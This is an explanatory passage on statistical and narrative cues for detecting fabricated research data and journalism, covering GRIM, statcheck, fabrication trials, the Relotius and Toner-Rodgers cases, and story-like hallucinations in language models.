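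A model that can run code may generate numbers with a program instead of writing the digits directly. If the program draws patients' ages and blood pressures from bell curves, the digits depend on those curves and on how the program rounds. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used customised versions of ChatGPT to fabricate clinical datasets, then examined them with forensic tests. The warning signs included very weak correlations between variables and distributions with suspicious shapes. After refinement, the datasets failed only 14 of 304 statistical tests (4.6%), about the rate expected of genuine data at a 5% threshold. Four of the refined datasets passed the whole analysis as authentic.

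## Impossible numbers and trials of the tests

Most of the suspicious results described so far could have happened by luck, though it was unlikely. Förster's control groups, for example, might have landed near the midpoint in all 12 studies. But an impossible number could not have come from the process that supposedly produced it. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) gives the example of the basketball player Magic Johnson, who is recorded as receiving 304.5 votes for Most Valuable Player in 1983, although nobody could cast half a vote.

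A reader needs no comparison data or calculation of odds to see that an impossible number is wrong, but honest error can produce one as easily as invention can.

### Averages that cannot occur

Suppose a paper reports that 25 people answered a question in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and that their average was 3.47. No set of answers could give that average, because the answers must add up to a whole number, and a total of 86 gives 3.44 while a total of 87 gives 3.48. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this into a routine check, named for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The test multiplies the reported average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people again, and checks whether the result matches the reported average. Here 3.47 × 25 is 86.75, which rounds to 87, and 87/25 is 3.48.

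With 25 people, an average can end in only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so someone who made one up without thinking about the sample size would fail the test about three times in four. With 75 people they would fail about one time in four, and with 100 or more the test doesn't work on averages with two decimals. Averaging several questions for each person has the same effect as adding people, so 25 people who answer five questions each count as 125, which is too many. Percentages are easier to test, because a percentage with one decimal is as precise as a proportion with three. For example, no whole number of people out of 847 gives 29.1%.

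The test can expose someone who changes the averages in a finished table. Brown and Heathers imagine an experiment on whether a soft drink makes people readier to believe that pigs can fly. The 28 drinkers average 4.79 and the 27 others average 4.27, which is not a significant difference. A dishonest researcher makes it highly significant by adding 0.40 to the first average and subtracting 0.40 from the second, but 28 people cannot average 5.19 and 27 cannot average 3.87. Brown and Heathers apparently overlooked that the honest version of their example fails the test too, because 27 people cannot average 4.27 (the nearest possible values are 4.26 and 4.30).

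Slips of this kind are common in real papers. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals and found averages they could test in 71 of them, of which 36 contained at least one impossible value. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and received data or an explanation for nine. All nine contained reporting errors, mostly with mundane causes. Several authors had given the wrong sample size, for instance by excluding participants without reducing the count. In one spreadsheet, a formula treated the average and standard deviation of one group as data from the other.

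For the other 12 articles, the authors refused, did not reply, could not be reached or never sent what they had promised. A fabricator would have good reason not to cooperate, so the nine cases don't show that the rest were innocent.

Honest errors are common enough that a single impossible average is only weak evidence of fabrication. If about half of ordinary testable papers contain an impossible average, the likelihood ratio could not be much above 2, even if every fabricated paper contained one. A 2% probability of fabrication would rise only to about 4%.

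Impossible averages are more suspicious when the result of the significance test follows exactly from them, a combination Brown and Heathers describe. Statistical software calculates the averages and the test from the same data, so a typing slip in one average makes it inconsistent with the test. If the two match, someone may have typed invented averages into an online calculator.

### Standard deviations and p-values

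Whole-number answers also restrict the possible values of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and its square root, the standard deviation. If five people answer in whole numbers, their variance can be 0.16 only if their mean ends in .2 or .8. Anaya's GRIMMER test runs GRIM on the mean, then checks whether any set of whole numbers could give the reported standard deviation, and finally whether that standard deviation is possible with that mean. The test becomes weaker as samples grow, and Anaya expects the errors it finds to range from typing slips to fraud.

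A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Anyone can recalculate it from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. The program statcheck does this for the results it finds in a paper's text and flags any mismatch that rounding can't explain. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on 30,717 articles and found results it could read in 16,695. Half of those had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that may have changed whether a result counted as significant.

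A flagged p-value can be correct. Researchers who test for an effect in only one direction may halve it, and those who run many tests may raise it to compensate. The program partly accounts for the first practice but not the second. It also misses many results because it reads only those in the exact format of the American Psychological Association. In a check on 49 articles, it found 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, showed that the program misses a result if a semicolon replaces a comma, and that it misreads many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square. Böschen concludes that nobody should use it to detect irregularities.

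Nuijten and colleagues also found that the serious errors were more common among p-values reported as significant than among those reported as nonsignificant. Some researchers may be adjusting their results slightly to reach significance. But honest researchers are also more likely to recheck a disappointing result than a welcome one, which would produce the same imbalance.

GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck all check whether the numbers in a paper agree with each other. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes this from agreement with an outside source. If someone invents data and then does the sums correctly, the results will pass all three tests.

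### Fabrications made to order

In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel, Wicherts and van Assen tested detection methods on data other than the frauds that had inspired those methods. They paid psychologists to fabricate data, then tried to distinguish it from genuine data. Hartgerink's doctoral thesis, *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (2020), gives the full results.

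The first of their two trials used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In the classic experiment, some people considered whether African countries made up more or less than 10% of the United Nations, then guessed 25% on average. Others started from 65% and guessed 45%. For the trial, 39 researchers invented averages and standard deviations for four anchoring questions, such as one about the height of Mount Everest. The results had to show an effect of the anchor and no difference between men and women. A spreadsheet ran the significance tests as they typed and displayed a tick when the results met these requirements. Participants could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose data were hardest to identify as fabricated could win another $50. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, a large replication project.

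The second trial used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. They are slower when the word names a different colour. For the trial, 28 researchers invented data for 25 individual participants, giving each an average response time and a standard deviation for matching and for conflicting words. Each researcher received €100, with another €100 for the three best fabricators, and explained their methods in an interview. The genuine data were 21 datasets from a later Many Labs project.

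The table gives the AUC for each method. A value below 0.5 means the method tended to rank genuine data as more suspicious than invented data.

| What the method examines | Anchoring (39 invented, 36 genuine) | Stroop (28 invented, 21 genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variation in standard deviations | 0.26 or 0.54 as planned; 0.76 or 0.83 after revision | 1.00 |
| Size of the effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
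| Relation between averages and standard deviations | not tested | 0.82 and 0.83 |
| Relation between averages for the two kinds of word | not tested | 0.71 |
| Relation between standard deviations for the two kinds of word | not tested | 0.55 or 0.84 |
| Groups that are too alike (p-values too high) | 0.50 and 0.52 | not tested |
| First digits of averages | not tested | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| First digits of standard deviations | not tested | 0.16 and 0.55 |
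| Last digits | not tested | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Several methods combined | 0.58 as planned; up to 0.68 after revision | 0.96 |

The test for too little variation, which Simonsohn used on Sanna's hot sauce data, did badly at first because the team's planned version assumed that the standard deviations from all four anchoring questions should be equally large. Guesses about Everest and about daily births need not vary to the same degree. One form of this version flagged all 75 datasets, including the genuine ones. When the team compared only standard deviations that should have been similar, the better form reached an AUC of 0.83. At a strict threshold, it flagged 9 of the 39 invented datasets and none of the genuine ones. The team had tried 28 variants by then, so 0.83 may overstate the test's accuracy.

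In the Stroop trial, the same approach separated the invented datasets from the genuine ones perfectly, but only because the team could compare the two and see that the invented ones were more extreme. All 49 datasets had p-values of 0.006 or less on this test. An investigator who had only one of them and used the usual threshold of 0.05 would have judged it suspicious, whether or not it was genuine.

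The first-digit test did worse than guessing because real response times fall within a narrow range. Nobody responds in under 50 milliseconds, and few people take more than two seconds, so the averages don't follow Benford's law. The invented averages were more spread out and came closer to it. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen wrote in their plan for the trial, *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (2016), that they expected the law to be no help, and they left it out of the combined score. Treating conformity to the law as suspicious would have worked very well here, but an investigator would need to have seen genuine response times to know that.

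Testing last digits was nearly useless, catching at best 2 of the 28 invented datasets and also flagging 2 genuine ones. Random-number generators do not explain this, because the test did no better on the nine fabricators who had not used one than on the nineteen who had. These psychologists were evidently better at inventing unpredictable digits than the people who made up lottery numbers for Mosimann and colleagues.

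The fabricators also avoided making men and women too similar in the anchoring data, an error of the kind Carlisle looked for in baseline tables. Hartgerink suggests that they avoided it because they could see those differences as they worked. In the Stapel and Förster cases, the excessive regularity was in patterns across groups or experiments, which a fabricator who fills in one table at a time may never look at.

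### Relations between variables

A fabricator can make each column of a dataset look realistic and still get the relations between columns wrong. In real data, people who respond more slowly on average also tend to have more variable response times. Someone inventing the numbers may not know this, or may not know how strong the relation should be.

To use this as a cue, an analyst calculates the correlation in the suspect data and compares it with the same correlation in genuine studies. If the genuine correlations average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a correlation of 0.20 would be unremarkable, but 0.50 would be almost four standard deviations above the average. A correlation can also be suspiciously low, so the test has to count deviations in both directions. That probably explains why the table's AUC for the relation between standard deviations was 0.55 when the team ranked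 the correlations by size, but 0.84 when they measured how far each one lay from the genuine average.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the team used the same 21 genuine datasets to work out what was normal and to test whether normal data would pass. A new genuine study with slightly different participants or equipment might look stranger than any of the 21. The method also needs either raw data or a paper that reports the relevant correlations, and readers often have neither.

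### Retracted papers and tidy numbers

Crone tried several methods on 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, and on 366 comparison papers, chosen from the same journals and years and with similar methods where possible. Not every paper contained the numbers needed for every test.

| Measure | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
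| Averages and standard deviations that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| p-values with a minor error | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| p-values with an error that changed significance | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Papers with at least one error that changed significance | 17.6% | 25.1% |
| Median effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Averages in the retracted papers failed the GRIM test only about 1.3 times as often as those in the other papers. This result is shaky because few papers stated how many people were in each group. Crone had to estimate it, for example by dividing 50 participants among four groups and rounding down to 12. A wrong estimate would often make an honest average fail, so it is odd that only 11 of the 103 testable papers contained an impossible average, compared with half of those that Brown and Heathers examined. Crone accepts that the test may have been inconclusive.

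Misreported p-values were less common in the retracted papers, so there is no sign here that fabricators make more mistakes than honest researchers. For whole papers, the difference could easily be chance, because statcheck could read only 34 of the retracted papers and found a serious error in six.

Fabricated figures can pass consistency tests that honest ones fail. An honest researcher drops participants, loses some answers, reruns the analysis and copies numbers from one program to another, and any of these steps can leave two figures in the paper that no longer match. A fabricator can skip most of these steps. If they invent a complete data file and analyse it with software, the averages will be arithmetically possible and the p-values will match the test statistics. If they start with the p-value they want, they can work backwards to a test statistic that fits. In the anchoring trial,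 the spreadsheet calculated the tests from the invented averages, so even a careless fabricator got consistent results. Crone also suggests that fabricators may check their figures with special care to avoid suspicion.

Crone adds that a lack of reporting errors might be a subtle hint of fabrication, but it would be a very weak one. About 44% of the retracted papers that statcheck could read had no minor errors, compared with 34% of the comparison papers, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Many honest authors are careful, and some run statcheck before submitting a paper.

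### Effects that are too large

Effect size was the only cue that worked in both Hartgerink trials and in Crone's study. Crone measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.57 means the average member of the higher group scores higher than about 72% of the lower group, and a d of 0.95 raises that to about 83%.

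In the anchoring trial, the invented effects had a median correlation of 0.89 and the genuine ones 0.66. Depending on the question, 54% to 67% of the invented effects were larger than any effect from the 36 genuine laboratories. In the Stroop trial, only 3 of the 28 invented effects fell within the genuine range.

Fabricators probably make effects too strong because they know which way a result should go but not how weak it usually is. Real participants get bored, misunderstand the question or already know the answer, which weakens the effect. The spreadsheets in the trials also showed a tick for a significant result but no warning for one that was too strong. In the Stapel case, some papers reported effects that accounted for up to 95% of the variation in people's responses. Such results are nearly impossible, because unreliable measurements limit how strongly two variables can correlate.

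A random-number generator may help a fabricator avoid this mistake. For the 11 fabricators in the anchoring trial who used one, the AUC for effect size averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the 28 who did not. But the fabricators chose their own methods, the groups were small, and the Stroop trial showed no such difference.

Crone's evidence is weaker than the gap between the medians suggests. Effects in both sets of papers varied so much that one large effect is weak evidence of fabrication. Crone also compared individual retracted papers with their comparison papers and found significantly larger effects in 19 of the 36 retracted papers with enough data, a detection rate of 53%. But Crone did not run the same test on honest papers, so the test's false positive rate is unknown. Even the comparison papers had large effects by the standards of psychology, where one survey of published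 correlations found a median equivalent to a d of about 0.32.

Using retracted papers is also somewhat circular. They are the ones whose authors got caught, and *Can I trust this paper?* calls retractions probably only the tip of the iceberg. Many of the retracted papers Crone used came from the areas of psychology in which Stapel worked, and Stapel's investigators had treated very large effects as a sign of fabrication. A cue that helps investigators find frauds will be common among the frauds they have found. A fabricated paper with modest effects might never have been retracted and could even be among the comparison papers.

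The trials with invented data avoid this problem, because the team knew exactly which datasets were false. But their fabricators were volunteers working for a gift card or €100, with no career at stake and no co-authors to convince. They had to fill in a whole template, whereas a real fraudster may change only a few values in an otherwise honest dataset. Some volunteers in the Stroop trial did use genuine open data to make theirs, and the better methods still worked well there. All the volunteers also knew that their data would be tested, which may have made them more careful than a fraudster who expects no scrutiny. It is hard to say whether these differences make the AUCs too high or too low. But both designs found exaggerated effects, and because their faults differ, that agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real.

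### Why the tests need genuine data beside them

The Stroop results show why the Hartgerink team advise investigators to compare suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. Without that comparison, an investigator using the test for too little variation at a standard threshold would have accused all 21 genuine laboratories.

The comparison data must also be free of selection bias. Journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be larger than true ones, and an invented effect may not stand out among them. Hartgerink therefore recommends taking typical effect sizes from large replication projects, which report their results whatever they are. Selection bias may be one reason effect size worked so much better as a test in the Stroop trial than in Crone's study, which had to rely on ordinary published papers.

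The team oppose automatic screening of the literature partly because the tests depend heavily on their assumptions, and partly because of the base rate of fabrication. More than half of the datasets in their trials were fabricated, but Hartgerink calculates that if only 2% of cases were, a test that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases would produce flags that were correct only about 29% of the time. The thesis then describes this as roughly one false detection in three instead of about seven in ten, which is the kind of mistake an honest author can make and a consistency check can find.

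They see a use for the better methods in peer review and in formal investigations, where fabrication is more likely to begin with, provided there is other evidence too. A second researcher who doesn't know what the first one suspected should examine any anomaly. If an author has several suspect studies, investigators can identify the cues that stand out in one and test for them in the others, which guards against choosing a cue to fit the data. Invented data can be realistic in some respects and not in others, so investigators should not expect every method to find a problem, and passing a test does not clear an author.

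## Claims that fit the story too well

People who invent results tend to make the effects too large. Claims without numbers can also seem too good, as when a stranger's remark sums up a reporter's whole article or a witness remembers exactly the detail the prosecution lacked.

Narrative fit can mean that a claim agrees with a hypothesis, that its parts form a coherent account, or that it matches what its audience hopes or fears. Suppose the hospital manager had promised that the new ordering system would halve supply costs. A reported saving of 50% then agrees with the manager's hypothesis. The report is also coherent if it adds that every ward used to order the same supplies twice, that the system stopped this, and that the nurses who opposed it now praise it, because these details explain each other and leave nothing unexplained. If the hospital is nearly bankrupt, the report also matches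 what its audience hopes to hear. A claim can have some of these features without the others. A report that costs had doubled would contradict the manager's hypothesis, but it could still be coherent, and it would match the fears of everyone who had opposed the system.

### When fit counts against a claim

The argument for treating fit as a cue has two premises. The first is that people who invent a result usually choose one that serves the story. The second is that real results are often untidy, and an honest report has to include the untidy parts, for example that one ward saved nothing or that a witness got the day wrong. If both premises hold, a perfect fit is more common among fabrications than among honest claims, so finding one should raise the probability of fabrication.

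The main objection to treating fit as a sign of fabrication is that true theories also produce results that fit. A physics student who drops twenty stones and reports that all twenty fell gives no reason for suspicion, because an honest student would report the same thing. Fit counts against a claim only when honest work would have produced some results that didn't fit.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a fabricated claim is than an honest one to fit its story this well. Even if every fabrication fitted perfectly, the ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the share of honest claims that fit equally well. It is at most 1.1 if 90% of honest claims would fit, but could be as high as 10 if only 10% would. Fisher argued this way about Mendel's results. He accepted Mendel's theory but thought that honest counts would have missed its predictions by more.

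Readers can rarely estimate how often honest work would produce evidence that doesn't fit the story, though they sometimes can for a series of experiments or a group of witnesses.

### Studies that all succeed

A study's power is its chance of giving a significant result if the effect it looks for is real. If a paper reports five independent studies with 60% power each, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With 80% power it is 33%, and with 95% power it is 77%. A paper with five studies of modest power should therefore usually contain at least one failure, even if its hypothesis is true. A test for excess success multiplies the studies' estimated powers, and a very low product is a warning sign.

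A fabricator can make all five studies succeed every time. Compared with honest researchers who publish everything, that gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.078, or about 13. But the comparison leaves out researchers who ran ten studies and published the five that worked. Suppose that out of 100 papers with five studies each, 2 are fabricated, 50 are selective and 48 are complete. All the fabricated and selective papers show five successes, as do about 4 of the complete ones. Of those 56 papers, 2 are fabricated and 50 are selective, so a perfect record raises the probability of fabrication from 2% to only 3.6%, and the probability of selective reporting from 50% to about 90%.

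The usual reply to anyone who reads excess success as a sign of fraud is that selective reporting and flexible analysis can also produce it, and psychology gives this reply a lot of support. Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* discusses a 2011 article by Daryl Bem that reported nine barely significant results in favour of extrasensory perception. If extrasensory perception does not exist, the chance of nine false positives in nine studies is about 2 in a trillion. Other researchers could not replicate the findings, and the blog attributes Bem's results to his dropping unpromising studies and analysing the rest flexibly. It also quotes the social psychologist Roy Baumeister, who said openly that he had left out less successful studies because "that is how the field works".

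The statistician Gregory Francis tested articles with several studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found excess success in about 82% of those he could test. Even if every fabricated article showed excess success, the likelihood ratio for fabrication in that journal could not be much above 1.2.

In 2023 Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl published seven experiments suggesting that passing through a virtual doorway weakens anchoring, the effect that Hartgerink's team used in their first trial. All seven succeeded, and selection should be harder to blame because the psychologists had preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. Francis calculated that an unbiased set of studies would do so well only 1.1% of the time. The three psychologists replied that they had reported every preregistered study and had replicated the effect in a larger sample.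 They also cited Simonsohn's objection that such tests produce false alarms when critics choose their targets after seeing the results.

Replication Index correctly answers that a critic's choice of which suspicious results to publish does not change any single probability. But about 11 in every 1,000 unbiased articles would look at least this bad, and readers who see only the suspicious results can't tell how many articles the critic tested. The blog's estimate of the experiments' average power is a better argument. The estimate was 13%, with a plausible range from 5% to 57%, and even at 57%, seven successes in a row would occur only 2% of the time. However, seven results are little to base an estimate on, the blog accepts that its tests do not identify a cause, and nothing in the exchange points to fabrication.

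### Witnesses who all agree

Agreement between witnesses can also be too good. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people. Suppose a witness picks the suspect with probability 0.5 if the suspect is guilty and 0.1 if innocent. The likelihood ratio in favour of guilt is then 5 if one witness picks the suspect, 25 if two independent witnesses do, and nearly 10 million if ten do.

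Now suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the line-up itself, so that everyone picks the suspect. Perhaps the suspect is the only one with a beard. For n witnesses who all pick the suspect, the likelihood ratio becomes

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ)

This ratio is 0.2575/0.0199, or about 13, for two witnesses but only 1.1 for ten. The last column of the table assumes that half of all suspects are guilty.

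| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Likelihood ratio if the line-up is always sound | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of a faulty line-up | Chance that the line-up was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 3% |
| 2 | 25 | 12.9 | 7% |
| 3 | 125 | 12.2 | 14% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 4.1 | 39% |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.1 | 95% |

Ten honest witnesses at a sound line-up would all recognise a guilty suspect only about once in 1,000 times, while a faulty line-up produces that result every time. So when all ten agree, a fault is the best explanation, even though faults are rare. However, the likelihood ratio for guilt never falls below 1, so unanimity can make the identifications worthless but doesn't make the suspect any more likely to be innocent. A reader who finds a story too good to be true should likewise doubt how it came about and judge the claim on the other evidence.

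Gunn and colleagues took their figures from experiments with eyewitnesses, who picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that a biased line-up leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect. With a 1% chance of bias, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. On these figures, nine identifications out of ten are stronger evidence of guilt than ten out of ten (likelihood ratios of about 4.4 and 1.4), because a dissenting witness makes it less likely that the line-up was biased.

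Under a rule of ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all 23 found guilty. The rule has been compared to distrusting claims that fit too well, but the Talmud gives a different reason for it. Judges had to postpone a sentence until the next day in case someone thought of a new point for the defence, and in a unanimous court nobody was looking for one.

The numbers in the table depend on the assumption that a fault affects every witness equally. If witnesses viewing a biased line-up still identified guilty suspects somewhat more often than innocent ones, enough witnesses would eventually settle whether a suspect was guilty. The fault also need not involve dishonesty. Ten newspapers may agree on a quotation because they all copied it from one agency report, in which case their agreement is evidence only that the agency published it.

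### Why a good fit reassures readers

Most readers are less suspicious of a claim that fits the story well. One reason is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. They told people about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some people may have taken the first answer to mean that Linda was not a feminist, but the error remained common when the wording ruled that out.

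The feminist detail makes the answer less probable, but more believable because it suits the description of Linda. Similarly, "costs halved because the system stopped duplicate orders" sounds more likely than "costs halved", even though it adds a second claim that could be false. If a story contains ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%.

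This is consistent with the finding that honest accounts of an event tend to contain more detail. A detail can be evidence that the speaker was there, which may give the listener good reason to believe the whole account. The fallacy is believing a detail because it fits the rest of the story.

Readers also check welcome claims less, as researchers do with their own results. An editor has little reason to look for flaws in a story that everyone wants to print. Fit can therefore be a weak sign of fabrication even if fabricators don't prefer welcome claims. Suppose they produce 100 welcome claims and 100 unwelcome ones, and readers expose half of the unwelcome ones but only a tenth of the welcome ones. Of the 140 fabrications that survive, 90 (64%) are welcome. If half of honest claims are welcome, then a welcome claim that nobody has challenged has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of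 fabrication.

### Claas Relotius

In December 2018 the German news magazine Der Spiegel disclosed that Claas Relotius, one of its star reporters, had been inventing people, scenes and entire stories. Brigitte Fehrle, a journalist who sat on the three-member commission that investigated, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that nearly all of his texts proved to be incorrect or completely false.

The details in Relotius's stories fit their themes remarkably well. Columbia Journalism Review recalls that in his story about an embattled abortion clinic, the song playing was Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down". *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of Der Spiegel's commission, shows that experienced journalists had noticed this neatness and explained it away. When the commission asked reporters whether they had wondered how such a young colleague could deliver one extraordinary story after another,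 most replied that they had thought he was better than they were, or that he always seemed to be lucky.

The editor-in-chief, Klaus Brinkbäumer, remembered finding the opening of one story too perfect. The story was about two boys, supposedly brothers, whom Islamic State had used for suicide attacks. Brinkbäumer had doubts because he knew from his own reporting how prison interviews go in countries like Iraq, but the same doubts appeared in the text, and he let it pass.

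Jurors for the Nannen Prize, a German journalism award, thought another story, about Syrian refugee children, was too smooth, but they later disagreed about what they had meant. Christian Krug, then editor of the magazine Stern, said several jurors had doubted that everything had happened as described. Brinkbäumer, also a juror, remembered only criticism of the language and structure. The head of a journalism school supported Brinkbäumer's account, and Krug then qualified his own. Once a fraud is public, people can easily remember a vague unease as suspicion.

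An untidy story could even count against Relotius. Dirk Kurbjuweit, another senior editor, once commissioned a piece from him, supplied some of the contacts and supervised him as he completed it. The result disappointed Kurbjuweit because it lacked the usual storytelling and was "no real Relotius".

His superiors believed him partly because he gave them what they wanted. Matthias Geyer, who ran his department, praised a largely invented report from the small town of Fergus Falls, Minnesota, for finally making clear what was going on in America. When the scandal broke, Ullrich Fichtner, another editor at the magazine, wrote that an editor's first reaction to such stories is "to be pleased, not suspicious", according to Columbia Journalism Review.

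Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, exposed Relotius after the magazine made them work together on a story about the US–Mexico border. Moreno covered the migrants on the Mexican side, while Relotius described a militia hunting them in Arizona. Moreno was surprised that Relotius had gained access to the militia so quickly, because a photographer who had worked in the area for 20 years had never managed it. He then discovered that a man Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof.

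Moreno sent his evidence to Geyer, whose department handed it to Relotius and asked for a written reply. During a trip to the United States, Moreno tracked down two of the story's main characters and filmed them. Both said they did not know Relotius, and Maloof held up his hands to show they lacked the tattoos in the story. Relotius countered with an email he had doctored. According to Moreno, Fichtner doubted the videos and said nobody knew what Moreno had offered the men. The editors were thus far more sceptical of Moreno's unwelcome claim than they had been of Relotius's stories. Two weeks after Moreno's first warning, they printed a cover story with passages supposedly from the Pacific island of Kiribati, which Relotius had never visited. According to DW (2018), he won the German Reporter Award for best reportage less than three weeks before the magazine exposed him.

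Simple checks had found problems years earlier. In 2015 a reader looked up one of the stories on Google and sent the editors a list of errors, but got no answer. In 2017 colleagues from the magazine's television company found one of the two boys from the suicide-bombing story. His name and prison were different from those in the story, and the boys were probably not brothers, but Relotius talked his way out of it.

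A story's neatness alone would have been a poor basis for an accusation, because a reporter might have tidied up real events. The magazine's managers write in their preface to the commission's report that other journalists, who had not committed fraud, had also bent facts and the order of events to make their stories more dramatic, and that this was common in other newsrooms. It helped that Moreno knew how hard it was to get near such a militia, and he went to Arizona to ask questions.

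### Aidan Toner-Rodgers

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described how a large American company had given 1,018 of its scientists, in a randomised order, an artificial intelligence tool that proposes new materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output because they could tell which of the tool's suggestions were promising, while the bottom third gained little. The paper also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

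On the day MIT disowned Toner-Rodgers's paper, the materials researcher Ben Shindel published *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* in The BS Detector, listing what had looked too neat. Every question in the paper had a clear and significant answer. The company's hundreds of teams were similar in size, did similar work and recorded the same measurements. Shindel found the layoffs particularly hard to believe. According to the paper, the company dismissed 3% of its researchers in the last month of the data, and 83% of them were in the bottom quarter for judging the tool's suggestions. Toner-Rodgers called this consistent with the theory.

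Significant results on every measure are weaker evidence of fabrication than they seem. A large experiment with large effects has high statistical power, so an honest one might well have produced them. The measures also came from the same scientists, so the results were not independent. The layoffs are more suspicious, but a company that had learned to value good judgement might really have dismissed people who lacked it.

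Shindel's other objections relied on knowledge of the field. Very few American companies employ that many people to discover materials, and fewer still divide them fairly evenly among metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. The paper also measured how new each crystal structure was, using a technique that is difficult even for specialists. Its results looked much like a graph in an earlier study of drugs, although there is little reason to expect metal alloys to follow the same pattern.

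By contrast, two MIT economists praised the same paper, even though its results contradicted what they had expected or hoped. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, doubted that AI would do much for productivity, and David Autor hoped it would reduce inequality. Lahart reports in *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* that Acemoglu called the research "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored". Dugan and Lahart write in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the findings "resembled the messiness of real life".

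The findings fit the paper's own theory, in which AI benefits people with good judgement, but not the expectation that AI would help everybody or nobody. A reader who treats fit as a warning sign therefore has to say which story the claim fits, and two careful readers may choose different ones. The paper did match one hope shared by economists, who badly wanted data on what AI was doing inside companies. A witness cited it in Congress, and *Nature* covered it.

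One table in the paper contained a more definite warning. It compared the three groups of scientists who received the tool at different times, to show that they were alike beforehand. Metals specialists made up 34% of the first two groups and 20% of the third, yet the table gave the largest "normalized difference" between groups as 0.04. That measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation of a percentage like this can't exceed about 50 points, so a 14-point gap must give at least 0.28. The figures for polymer specialists and physicists are impossible for the same reason. An honest author might have used the wrong formula, but the error made the groups look much better matched than the table's own percentages did.

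The case began with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who thought the tool sounded too good for 2022, when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, and in February they took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee. Meanwhile, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Both companies later told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or given Toner-Rodgers data.

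MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It has kept the outcome of its review confidential. Dugan and Lahart conclude that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. He told other students that he had real data from a company and had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to withdraw. He has not named a company that confirms this.

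Dugan and Lahart also found that an early draft described 421 teams and a later one 221, and that the tool's share of idea generation fell from more than three-quarters to 57% between drafts. Such changes can be honest, as when an author drops some teams or corrects a calculation, but a supervisor who had compared the drafts could have asked to see the records behind them. People at the university say its economists have since discussed checking the raw data behind students' papers.

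### Story-like answers from language models

The premise that fabricators choose results to serve their story does not apply in the same way to a language model, which has no board to please or career to advance. Its false answers could still be more story-like than its true ones if it fills gaps in its information with whatever continues the text smoothly. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confabulation*, using three collections of conversations containing both hallucinated and true answers. Human annotators had labelled the answers in two of them, FaithDial and BEGIN. In the third, HaluEval, ChatGPT had generated false answers to set beside the true ones.

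Sui and colleagues trained a program to recognise stories in Reddit posts, then had it score each answer from 0 to 1 for how story-like it was. Hallucinated answers scored higher on average in all three collections. The last column of the table converts the averages and standard deviations into an approximate AUC, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Collection | Who wrote the answers | Hallucinated answers | True answers | Approximate AUC |
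|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | People and early models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.64 |
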